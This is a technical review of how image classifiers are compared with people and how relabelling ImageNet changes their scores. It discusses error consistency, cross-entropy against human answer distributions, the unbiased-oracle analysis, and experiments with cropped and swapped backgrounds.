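A higher score after reannotation is not evidence of a better model. Volkov and colleagues scored GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, on the same 48,114 images with the old labels and the new ones, and its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The higher figure may be a better estimate of what the model could already do, but it can't be compared with another model's top-1 accuracy from an earlier paper. To compare models, researchers have to score all of them on the same images, with the same labels and scoring rule.

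Volkov and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. They also run a stricter test, using crops that each contain exactly one annotated object, so that a model can't get credit for naming something else in the scene.

### The full spread of human answers

All the accuracy measures above count only the model's first choice, as either right or wrong. But a classifier usually gives a probability to every class, and people's answers also form a distribution. If 60% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, the 40% may contain useful information about the picture.

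In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected such distributions for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test images, or about 51 per image. Each of the 2,571 participants classified 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names for each. The team chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide. People make so few errors on sharp pictures from clearly separate classes that a small number of answers would show little variation.

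To compare a model with these answers, the team used cross-entropy:

−(1/*N*) Σ Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) log *q*(*c* | *x*).

The second sum runs over the classes. *p*(*c* | *x*) is the fraction of people who chose class *c* for image *x*, and *q*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the model gave it. Lower values are better. For the blurry animal, a model that gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.40 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. An overconfident model that gives "cat" 0.98, "dog" 0.01 and "truck" 0.01 gets 1.85. A third model that gives "cat" 0.60, "truck" 0.39 and "dog" 0.01 does worst, at 2.15. All three models would answer "cat", so they have the same accuracy on this image.

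The best possible value in this example is 0.67 rather than zero because people disagree. A high average can therefore result from ambiguous images as well as from a poor model, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing models on the same images. The team also reported second-best accuracy, a simpler measure that checks the model's second choice.

Ordinary classifiers did not reproduce human uncertainty well. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight types of network on the distributions of human labels and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels. The second choices of the networks trained on distributions were about 5% more accurate on average. Their ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 84.5% compared with 83.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and 51.4% compared with 49.4% on a set of less similar images. The human disagreement evidently contained some information about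 the pictures.

Cross-entropy does not show why people disagreed. A split vote may come from a blurry picture, two similar classes or careless clicking, and a model scores better for reproducing the split in all three cases. Cross-entropy also requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be used to score a chatbot that returns only one class name. Collecting enough answers would be much harder for 1,000 classes, since people can't search a list that long for every picture.

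### Comparing patterns of confusion

A confusion matrix is a table that shows which classes an observer mixes up. The entry in row *j* and column *k* is

(number of class-*j* images given answer *k*) / (number of class-*j* images).

In a confusion matrix, correct answers lie on the diagonal. If a model and a group of people both put many wolves in the "husky" column and few in the "teapot" column, their matrices look alike. Tsipras and colleagues compared 11 broad groups because a table with a million entries is too large to inspect.

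Class-level error divergence, a measure based on modified confusion matrices, can compare two observers even if they saw different pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare people's errors on images distorted in different ways. The pattern of errors depended much more on how difficult the images were than on the type of distortion.

A confusion matrix doesn't record which images caused the errors. If a model and a person see the same 100 wolves and each call ten of them huskies, the entries for that error are identical, even if the person was wrong about a different ten wolves than the model. Snow in the background may have misled the model, and the shape of the ears may have misled the person.

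### Mistakes on the same images

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, which measures whether two observers, such as a person and a model, make mistakes on the same images. A confusion matrix does not show this. The calculation uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement is inevitable, since two accurate observers will both be right on most images even if they have nothing else in common. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, both are right with probability *p*₁*p*₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Adding these gives

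expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

The difference between observed and expected agreement is the part that chance does not explain. Since observed agreement can't exceed 1, this difference can be at most 1 − expected agreement. Dividing by that maximum gives

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. A value of 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

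If a model has an accuracy of 0.90 and a person has an accuracy of 0.80, their expected agreement by chance is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80% of the images, then *κ* = (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. On 100 images, the model makes 10 mistakes and the person makes 20. Agreement on 80 images means both are wrong on five of the same images, compared with two expected by chance.

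This pair could never reach a *κ* of 1. Even if the person misclassified all ten images that the model got wrong, they would also misclassify ten that the model got right. Agreement would then be 90%, and *κ* would be 0.16/0.26, or 0.62. A difference in accuracy therefore limits how high error consistency can be, even though the formula corrects for chance agreement.

In the extreme case where the first observer is perfect (*p*₁ = 1), the two observers agree exactly when the second is right, so observed and expected agreement both equal *p*₂ and *κ* is 0. A model that never makes a mistake thus gets the same score as one whose mistakes are unrelated to people's. If both observers are perfect, *κ* is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

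The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it an oven, the measure counts their errors as consistent. Xu and colleagues also report misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong class for the images they both got wrong.

Error consistency still needs an answer key. If a violin is mislabelled "cello" and both observers correctly say "violin", the formula counts this as a shared mistake. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this problem by using 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "car", instead of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This removes disputes about breeds, but their results don't cover fine distinctions.

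### What error consistency showed in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, all trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Most of the pictures were altered, because people and models both make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. Some were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

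On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, did no better than ResNet-50. The networks were much more consistent with one another than with people, even when their designs differed. The highest value, 0.793, was for two networks from different families on the line drawings.

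Higher ImageNet accuracy didn't bring a network's errors closer to people's on the line drawings or the conflicting pictures, though it did on silhouettes. Tsipras and colleagues found that more accurate models had more human-like patterns of error, but they compared confusions between broad groups of classes on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared errors on individual pictures, most of them altered to show a single object in an unfamiliar way. A model could improve on the first comparison without improving on the second, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

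The team concluded that people and networks were probably using very different strategies. High error consistency would not have proved that their strategies were similar, because two observers can make identical mistakes for different reasons.

### How certain the numbers are

Experiments with people often use only a few hundred pictures, so a few chance mistakes can change *κ* considerably. To measure this uncertainty, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded answers and recalculated *κ* for each, a method called bootstrapping. In simulations with a true *κ* of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 study.

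When they reanalysed that study, which pooled many experiments and 52 models, they still found that people were more consistent with one another than with the models. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They recommend using at least 1,000 trials per observer and pictures on which accuracy is around 75% and not above 90%.

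They also give *κ* a more intuitive meaning. If two observers are equally accurate, *κ* can be read as the probability that one copies the other's result on a given image, right or wrong, rather than answering independently. The value of 0.331 between people in the 2020 study is roughly what would result if one person copied the other's results on a third of the images.

### What it shows about newer models

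A model can become more consistent with people while becoming less accurate. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before showing them to a version of OpenCLIP. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, against an average of 0.43 between people. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average. They suggest that the blur imitates the loss of detail when people see a picture only briefly.

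They also calculated that the highest error consistency any model could reach on this benchmark was 0.674, at 67% accuracy. The limit was lower for more accurate models and fell towards zero as accuracy approached 100%. Error consistency therefore measures how human-like a model's mistakes are, and is a poor guide to whether people would accept its answers.

Xu and colleagues compared models with people at several levels of difficulty. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model was as consistent with people as people were with one another. On moderately distorted images, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

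Results for recent commercial models are more mixed on the silhouettes that Athreya and Malladi used. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human average of 71.9%. Only four of those also reached the average error consistency between people (0.489): GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest value, 0.589. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, was somewhat more accurate, but its error consistency was only 0.329, so a newer version's mistakes aren't necessarily more like people's.

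These values are rough because they come from only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. The human benchmark is also an average over pairs whose error consistency ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The result is good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee human-like errors, but not that any of the four leading models is more human-like than the others.

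## Do models gain points from cues that people do not use?

Tsipras and colleagues concluded that models seem to earn part of their accuracy from features of ImageNet that people do not notice, and that these features may not work elsewhere. The conclusion combines three claims:

1. When several labels would be valid, models can predict which one the dataset recorded.
2. They do so with cues that people do not use.
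3. Those cues fail outside the benchmark.

A model might predict recorded labels by recognising what the photographer wanted to show, as a person would, or by relying on a pattern that nobody notices but that works on any photograph. Relabelled images can show whether models predict the recorded label, but to find out which cues they use, researchers have to alter the pictures or compare models that learned in different ways. Only unfamiliar pictures can show whether a cue fails.

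### The 650 mismatched images

The original evidence comes from the 650 images in which the object annotators considered the main one was not the object ImageNet labelled. A model that always named the main object would score zero on these images. But models did better than choosing one of the objects at random, so they had learned something about which object ImageNet labels.

People tended to choose the uniform for the pictures labelled "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models had learned that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmet seldom appears in pictures labelled "military uniform".

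A simple calculation shows how much this imbalance is worth. Suppose that the two classes are equally large, that a share *u* of the "pickelhaube" pictures also show a uniform, and that a share *h* of the "military uniform" pictures also show the helmet. Among pictures that show both objects, the share labelled "pickelhaube" is

*u* / (*u* + *h*).

If *u* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.02, the share is 98%. A model that answers "pickelhaube" whenever it detects both objects will almost always match the label, while a random choice between the two will match it half the time.

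The same formula explains why models can't always do this. Nearly every picture of a space bar shows a keyboard, and most pictures of keyboards show a space bar. When *u* and *h* are equal, the formula gives one half, so the presence of both objects does not help a model predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues found classes that regularly appear together that models could not separate.

The pickelhaube rule relies on things anyone can see, the helmet and the uniform. People gave a different answer because the team had asked them for the main object, not for the search term that found the picture. Someone who had looked through a few hundred of the training pictures might guess the search term as well as a model does. The 650 images are therefore good evidence that models predict the recorded label, but weak evidence that they detect something people miss. Tsipras and colleagues wrote only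 that models "likely" pick up on biases of this kind.

### The unbiased oracle

Beyer and colleagues tested the same idea on many more classes. They imagined an "unbiased oracle", a model that knows every valid label for an image and picks one of them at random. For an image with a set of valid labels *L*(*x*), its chance of matching the original label is 1/|*L*(*x*)|, where |*L*(*x*)| is the number of labels in the set. Its expected accuracy on a class is the average of these chances:

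(1/*n*) Σ 1/|*L*(*x*)|.

The sum runs over the *n* images that have that original label and for which the new annotators accepted it.

If ImageNet had recorded one of each image's valid labels at random, every valid guess would have the same chance of matching it, and no model could expect to do better than the oracle, however well it recognised objects. A model that clearly beats the oracle must therefore have found a pattern in how the recorded labels were chosen.

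For "desktop computer", the oracle would score 29.9%, because 87% of the pictures also show a monitor, 78% a keyboard and more than 75% a desk. Two leading models of the time, Noisy Student and Assemble-ResNet-152, each scored 71.1%. The table compares the oracle with Noisy Student and with VGG16, a much older network.

| Class | Unbiased oracle | VGG16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
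| convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% |

VGG16 already beat the oracle by 30 points on the desktop computer class, so the newer models did not introduce the effect. VGG16 also makes ordinary recognition mistakes, which the oracle never does, so the comparison tends to understate how well a weak model has learned the labelling habits. VGG16 may therefore still have been biased on the three other classes where it scored lower.

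These are examples, and each class has at most 50 validation images. For a broader test, Beyer and colleagues took all classes on which the oracle would score below 90% and removed fine-grained animal classes, where annotators often make mistakes, which left 253. They sorted each model's accuracies on these classes from highest to lowest and did the same for the oracle. At every rank, the best models had higher accuracy than the oracle. They concluded that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet had come from exploiting biases in the labelling.

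### What the photographer meant to show

The oracle shows that recorded labels are predictable, but its random choice is a poor model of how people choose. Someone selling a computer photographs it on a desk with its monitor and keyboard and writes "desktop computer" in the caption, so the picture appears in a search for that term. People shown the photograph might also say "desktop computer" far more than 30% of the time, judging by what is in the centre and in focus.

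If the task is to name the subject of a photograph, composition is a legitimate cue, and a model that uses it has not learned a spurious feature. A spurious feature predicts the recorded label without being part of what makes that label correct. In that case, "exploiting biases" is too strong a description of the whole 41-point lead over the oracle on desktop computers.

The 650 mismatched images are partial evidence against this objection, because people judged another object to be the main one in them. But a viewer can misjudge what a photographer intended. For example, a collector may photograph a helmet on a uniformed mannequin, and a viewer who isn't interested in helmets will name the uniform as the main object.

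Volkov and colleagues give some evidence on how closely models follow what people notice. Their annotators marked objects as "dominant" if a person would notice them immediately. In 323 multi-label images, all the dominant objects shared one label. The study's supervised models are image classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, and the most accurate of them, EVA-02, gave that label 74.3% of the time. Among the multimodal language models, which also take images but were not trained mainly on ImageNet's labels, GPT-5.4 gave it 79.6% of the time and Qwen3-VL 67.8%. Each figure is uncertain by about five points because there are so few images. In most of these images, supervised models evidently name the object people notice, so any special labelling habits must matter in a minority of them.

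### Training rewards any feature that predicts the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could recognise it. This is a general reason to expect models to use cues that people don't.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

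*y* × *f*(*x*)

is above zero, after scaling *f* to have an average of zero and a variance of one. In their simplest version of training, the model adjusts the weight on each feature to make its total score agree with *y*. Only the correlation with the label affects the result. A tail and an invisible pattern of pixels earn the same weight if they predict the label equally well.

A useful feature is "robust" if it still predicts the label after someone makes small, deliberate changes to the picture, and "non-robust" if such changes can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures, the team took an ordinary training picture, such as one of a dog, and changed its pixels very slightly until a trained model classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled.

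A new model trained only on these pictures could still classify unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored 63.3% when the new labels were random. A few visible traces of the new class might have helped slightly in that version. In a stricter version, all pictures from the same original class received the same wrong label, so visible features pointed the new model to the wrong answer. It still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels, 64.4% in the stricter version and 96.6% after normal training.

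This is the strongest evidence that models can learn from patterns people can't see. It does not show how much of an ordinary model's score comes from those patterns, because the experiment removed the better cues. It also does not concern the choice between several valid labels, such as a habit of recording "pickelhaube" instead of "military uniform", because the invisible patterns predicted the correct class of new photographs.

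The result also shows that cues people do not use can still work on new pictures. These features worked on unseen test pictures from the same source as the training set, but they failed when someone deliberately altered the pixels.

Later work questioned how different these features are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with meaningful ones and are easier to interpret than they first appear, while others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images (pictures made to fool a model) and guessed which label a computer would give. They did much better than chance for most of the images, so people may perceive some cues that they would never use to name an object.

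### Comparing models that did and did not learn from ImageNet's labels

If supervised models owe part of their score to ImageNet's labelling habits, correcting the labels should help them less than it helps models that learned from other data. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, using 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. They left out most wildlife, which non-experts find difficult to label, but kept the dog breeds. Trained annotators relabelled the images, and the team scored 13 models against the original and the new labels.

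The table shows seven of the models. Like OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 matches pictures to written class names. The last column covers 1,894 images to which the annotators gave exactly one label, which differed from the original label.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change in points | Original label rejected (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal language model | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 | 24.8% (13th) |
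| InternVL3.5 | multimodal language model | 64.3% | 72.6% | +8.3 | 39.0% (1st) |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 | 37.9% (3rd) |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 | 38.3% (2nd) |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | matches pictures to text | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 | 33.9% (8th) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 | 27.2% (10th) |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 | 26.8% (12th) |

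EVA-02's accuracy barely changed under the new labels because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It was right under both sets of labels on 84.4% of the images. It lost 5.8 points on images where it had matched an original label that the annotators rejected, and gained 5.7 on images where they accepted an answer that had been counted as wrong. Qwen3-VL lost 2.9 points and gained 10.8, so its accuracy rose.

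In 2,972 images, the annotators rejected the original label but found some other ImageNet object. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of these images, GPT-4o on 38% and Qwen3-VL on 30%. This supports the claim that supervised models predict the label the dataset recorded, even where people think it is wrong. The result doesn't identify which cue the models use, because if the training set has the same mistake, a model can learn it from the visible features of the mislabelled object.

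The gains are harder to compare. EVA-02 had fewer wrong answers that could be corrected, on 9.9% of the images compared with 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Under the new scoring, 57% of EVA-02's supposed mistakes counted as correct, compared with 35% of Qwen3-VL's. Kisel and colleagues also counted every answer as correct on 1,345 images in which the annotators found no ImageNet object. This most helps the models whose answers had differed from the original labels on those images. Volkov and colleagues later left such images out and scored a partly different set of models on the whole validation set. The multimodal language models still gained five to six points, while EVA-02 gained 0.05 points.

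Comparing models within one family reduces the difference in starting scores. Kisel and colleagues tested two versions of DINOv3, an image model that learned mostly without labels. The first matched pictures to written class names, and the second used the labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training pictures. They scored 81.0% and 84.2% on the original labels. With the new labels, the first gained 4.1 points and the second gained 1.4. The second version was also a much larger network, which may have affected the result. Still, the result fits the explanation that exposure to ImageNet's labels, and not just high accuracy, makes a model gain less when those labels are corrected.

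### Images chosen because the labels disagree

EVA-02's fall from first place to twelfth is the most striking result in the comparison, and the least secure. The 1,894 images are in the group because the new annotators rejected the original label, so any model that gives that label is wrong by definition. A model that often matches ImageNet's labels, for whatever reason, is therefore at a disadvantage.

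The ranks also make the differences between models look larger than they are. The models ranked ninth to twelfth are within two points of one another, and the leader was right on only 39% of the images. EVA-02 does trail the leader by twelve points, which is well beyond chance for a group of this size.

A model also loses a point for a correct answer if the annotators wrongly rejected that label. Kisel and colleagues checked for this by having annotators re-examine the disputed images. The annotators saw the old label, the new label, and predictions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o had given a valid class name that disagreed with the new labels on 52% of the 1,894 images. In about half of these cases, or roughly a quarter of the whole group, the annotators overturned the first correction as completely wrong.

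Volkov and colleagues' results for older relabelling projects show how much this matters. For each project, they took the images whose original label the project had replaced with a single different one. They scored models on these images with the project's labels and then with their own 2026 labels, leaving out images in which they had found no ImageNet object.

| Project that rejected the original label | Images | EVA-02, project's labels | GPT-5.4, project's labels | EVA-02, 2026 labels | GPT-5.4, 2026 labels |
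|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 1,327 | 16.4% | 29.3% | 76.7% | 58.4% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 3,583 | 30.5% | 37.5% | 71.5% | 58.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 388 | 60.8% | 63.7% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 1,398 | 56.3% | 57.3% | 69.8% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.4 is ahead in all four rows when the models are scored with the same labels that were used to select the images, but EVA-02 is ahead in all four when they are scored with a different set. Both models usually do better with the 2026 labels, partly because these allow several answers per image, but that alone would not reverse the order. Many of the original labels rejected in the older projects were probably acceptable.

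The same could happen to the 1,894 images from March 2026 if another team relabelled them. EVA-02's low rank on these images can't show that it recognises objects less well than the multimodal models.

The difference in overall gains is more certain. Annotators overturned the corrections for about 500 images, or 1.6% of the 31,250. Even if the original label was right for all of these images and EVA-02 had predicted it each time, EVA-02 would regain only 1.6 points, far less than the 6.0 to 10.8 points that the multimodal language models gained.

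### Did model suggestions bias the annotators?

Kisel and colleagues' annotators could see 20 class names that a model had predicted for each image they labelled. This helped them remember the 1,000 classes, but could also have steered them towards answers that similar models give. Volkov and colleagues' later account of the project identifies the model as OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images. SigLIP also learned from captioned images, and three of the five multimodal language models (PaliGemma 2, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL) use a version of it to process images. If the suggestions influenced the annotators, these three models may have gained points.

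The bias can't explain the whole pattern. InternVL3.5, which came first on the images with rejected labels, uses a different image processor. The 2020 labels of Tsipras and colleagues provide a better check, because their candidate labels came from supervised models, which should favour EVA-02 if anything. Volkov and colleagues found that on that sample EVA-02 falls from 90.8% with the original labels to 84.7% with the 2020 labels, while GPT-5.4 rises from 71.3% to 73.9%. The scores with the 2020 labels leave out 316 images without a valid label, but the images are otherwise the same. Relabelling is again less favourable to the supervised model, although much of its six-point loss may come from the crowd workers' mistakes about animals.

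Kisel and colleagues also used an expert's labels for 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets. With these labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and the largest SigLIP 2 model's from 67.9% to 91.8%, while EVA-02's rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. The pattern did not hold for every multimodal model, since LLaVA-OneVision gained only 3.1 points. Four classes make a narrow test, but the labels don't depend on what non-experts can recognise.

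### Cutting objects out of their scenes

Comparing scores on different labels can't show which parts of a picture a model uses. Volkov and colleagues came closer to finding out by cropping the images. Their annotators had drawn a box around each object, and they tested models on 96,051 tight crops, which covered 33% of the original image on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops, each as large as possible without including another annotated object. These covered 82% of the image on average.

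| Model | Full image | Tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 89.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.4% | 58.0% | 77.8% |

EVA-02 lost 33.5 points on the tight crops, about twice as many as Gemma 4 or SigLIP 2. Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models depend more on the surrounding scene. If so, this would support both the claim about cues and the claim that these cues fail when the setting changes.

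But cropping affects more than the background. The team points out that supervised ImageNet models are trained on whole photographs and rarely on small, tightly cropped objects. The crops also make the task harder, because a model has to name every labelled object separately instead of any one of them. Every model would lose points for that reason, even one that ignored the background.

The expanded crops reduce the first problem, and most of the difference between the models disappears. EVA-02 loses 13.6 points, SigLIP 2 loses 10.1 and Gemma 4 loses 9.6. But these crops keep much of the scene, so they are a weaker test of whether a model needs it. Gemma 4 was the only multimodal language model the team tested on crops, because testing the others would have required too much computation.

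The test on cropped images did not compare models with people, who also use the surroundings. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of a white, cream-like substance on skin. One has a festival in the background and the other a beach, so viewers take the first to be body paint and the second to be sunscreen. Cropping out the background would remove the information a person needs to tell them apart. A drop in accuracy on cropped images therefore shows that a model uses context, but not that it uses more context than people do.

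### Changing the background

Replacing a background is a more direct test than removing it, because the object stays the same while the misleading cue changes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one test set, the new background came from the same class as the object, and in another, it came from a class chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much a model depends on the background matching the object.

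Models trained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 points higher with backgrounds from the right class than with random ones. ResNet-50's score, for example, fell from 82.3% to 76.3% with random backgrounds. For models trained directly on the nine classes, the difference was 13 to 22 points. In a deliberate search for the worst background for each object, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a model trained on the nine classes answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary photographs.

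Using the same cut-and-paste method in both test sets was an important control. ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the unaltered pictures and 14 points lower when objects were moved to another background of the right class. That drop was more than twice the additional loss from a random background, and rough edges and an unnatural arrangement may account for much of it. Comparing only unaltered pictures with random backgrounds would have made the whole 20-point loss look like dependence on the background.

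Xiao and colleagues also removed the objects and trained models on the backgrounds alone. These models scored around 40% to 50% on ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. The outline of the removed object may have helped a little, because its size is a clue to the class. To measure this, they took a model trained only on objects on black backgrounds and tested it on the background-only pictures, where it scored about 23%.

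To test whether backgrounds raise scores on the normal benchmark, they trained a model on pictures with random backgrounds, so that only the object predicted the label. It scored 17.3 points higher than an ordinarily trained model on test pictures with random backgrounds, but lower on the original pictures. Background cues had therefore helped on the benchmark and hurt when backgrounds were random, which is close to what Tsipras and colleagues suspected.

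Two features of the experiment limit how well it tests their argument. Every picture had a single marked object, so the experiment could not test which of several valid labels a model would choose. Using nine broad classes may also exaggerate the value of the background, since a forest helps to separate a bird from a fish but not one kind of bird from another. When the team trained models on finer classes to check this, the difference fell by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

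Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate ImageNet models were better at classifying images from the background alone, but less likely to misclassify an object shown against the wrong background. The second finding suggests that models had not improved on the benchmark mainly by relying more on backgrounds.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examines which parts of a picture activate each ImageNet class. For some classes, the background still activates the label almost every time when the object is hidden, across several types of network. In an example close to the pickelhaube, military uniforms seem to activate "bearskin", the tall fur hat that some guards wear. This supports the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues proposed, in which a uniform counts as evidence for a particular piece of headgear.

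Covering the object can itself affect the result. For the jacamar, a type of bird, the rate at which the background activated the label rose by 38.5 points after the researchers covered the bird. For one picture of a spider in its web, they tried a more natural edit, removing the spider with an image generator. The result suggested that the web was not the only reason for the increase. Some of the measured dependence on the background may therefore come from how a network reacts to a covered object.

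Multimodal language models use context too, with mixed effects. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised a LLaVA model's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71%, while an InternVL model did better with the background present. Training on data other than ImageNet evidently does not make a model's accuracy independent of the background.

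*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures how much 30 models that process both images and text rely on context, by erasing an object from a photograph and asking the model whether the object is there. The average reliance score was 0.274. But an object detector could still find the erased object in 20 of 100 edited photographs, perhaps because of a shadow or another trace. Excluding those photographs lowered the average to 0.228 and hardly changed the ranking of the models. After this correction, models that relied more on context also reported more absent objects in unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.89. However, these mistakes concern whether an object is present, not which of ImageNet's valid labels a model would choose.

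## Does a higher score still mean a better model?

When researchers correct ImageNet's labels, most models keep their rank, but the gaps between them change. A model that leads by several points has usually stayed ahead when tested with new labels or new images, but a lead of about one point is much less reliable, particularly when the two models were trained on different data. On some practical tasks, such as grading eye disease, even a large lead on ImageNet is a poor guide to which model will do better.

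Relabelling changes the order of two models only if it helps the trailing one by more than the gap between them. Suppose model A leads model B by *d* points under the original labels, and the new labels raise their scores by *r*(A) and *r*(B). A's new lead is

*d* + *r*(A) − *r*(B).

With Volkov and colleagues' 2026 labels, GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points and EVA-02 gained 0.05. EVA-02 still led by 13.7 points, down from 18.8.

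### Smaller gains under the 2020 labels

Beyer and colleagues were among the first to rescore a large group of models in this way. They collected predictions from 19 models, which gave about 13 candidate labels per image. To reduce the wrong suggestions while missing few correct labels, they then chose a smaller group of six models, which produced 7.4 candidates per image. Workers saw up to eight of these together, so they could compare "quill" with "feather boa" before deciding. Their answers produced the labels used to calculate ReaL accuracy.

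The team split the models into a weaker and a stronger half by top-1 accuracy on the original labels. Each extra point was associated with 0.86 points of accuracy on the new ReaL labels in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half. For example, ResNet-152 beats the older VGG-16 by 6.7 points on the original labels and 5.8 on the new ones. Noisy Student beats NASNet-A Large by 5.8 points on the original labels but only 3.0 on the new ones.

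The order barely changed. The team published both scores for 30 entries, and only two pairs swapped places. The entries in each pair were originally less than half a point apart.

### What the flatter slope means

A slope below 1 is not in itself a sign that models have learned ImageNet's labelling habits. Suppose people accept half of every model's supposed mistakes and never reject an original label. A model with top-1 accuracy *a* then has a ReaL accuracy of

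*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5 + 0.5*a*,

so each extra point brings half a point. The better model simply has fewer mistakes for the new labels to excuse. In this example, however, the slope is the same for weak and strong models. The fall from 0.86 to 0.51 therefore needs a further explanation.

A model gains top-1 accuracy but no ReaL accuracy when it switches from one valid answer to the one ImageNet recorded, such as from "desk" to "computer mouse". It loses ReaL accuracy if it switches from a valid answer to a recorded label that people reject. Such switches probably made up more of the progress among the stronger models. Those models may have become better at predicting which label ImageNet recorded, which would fit their lead over the unbiased oracle. They may also have run out of plain mistakes to correct, leaving mostly images with disputed labels. The slopes are consistent with both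 explanations.

The slope also had to fall eventually. The original labels are 90.02% accurate when measured against the new ones. A model with perfect top-1 accuracy would reproduce the original labels, so its ReaL accuracy would also be 90.02%. Noisy Student had already reached 90.55% with a top-1 accuracy of 88.38%. A later model that gained the remaining 11.6 points of top-1 accuracy would therefore be half a point less accurate on the new labels.

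In 2020 the strongest models were still improving in ways that people could recognise. Beyer and colleagues showed people the answers that each set of labels counted as wrong and asked whether they really were mistakes. The number of clear mistakes fell steadily as top-1 accuracy rose.

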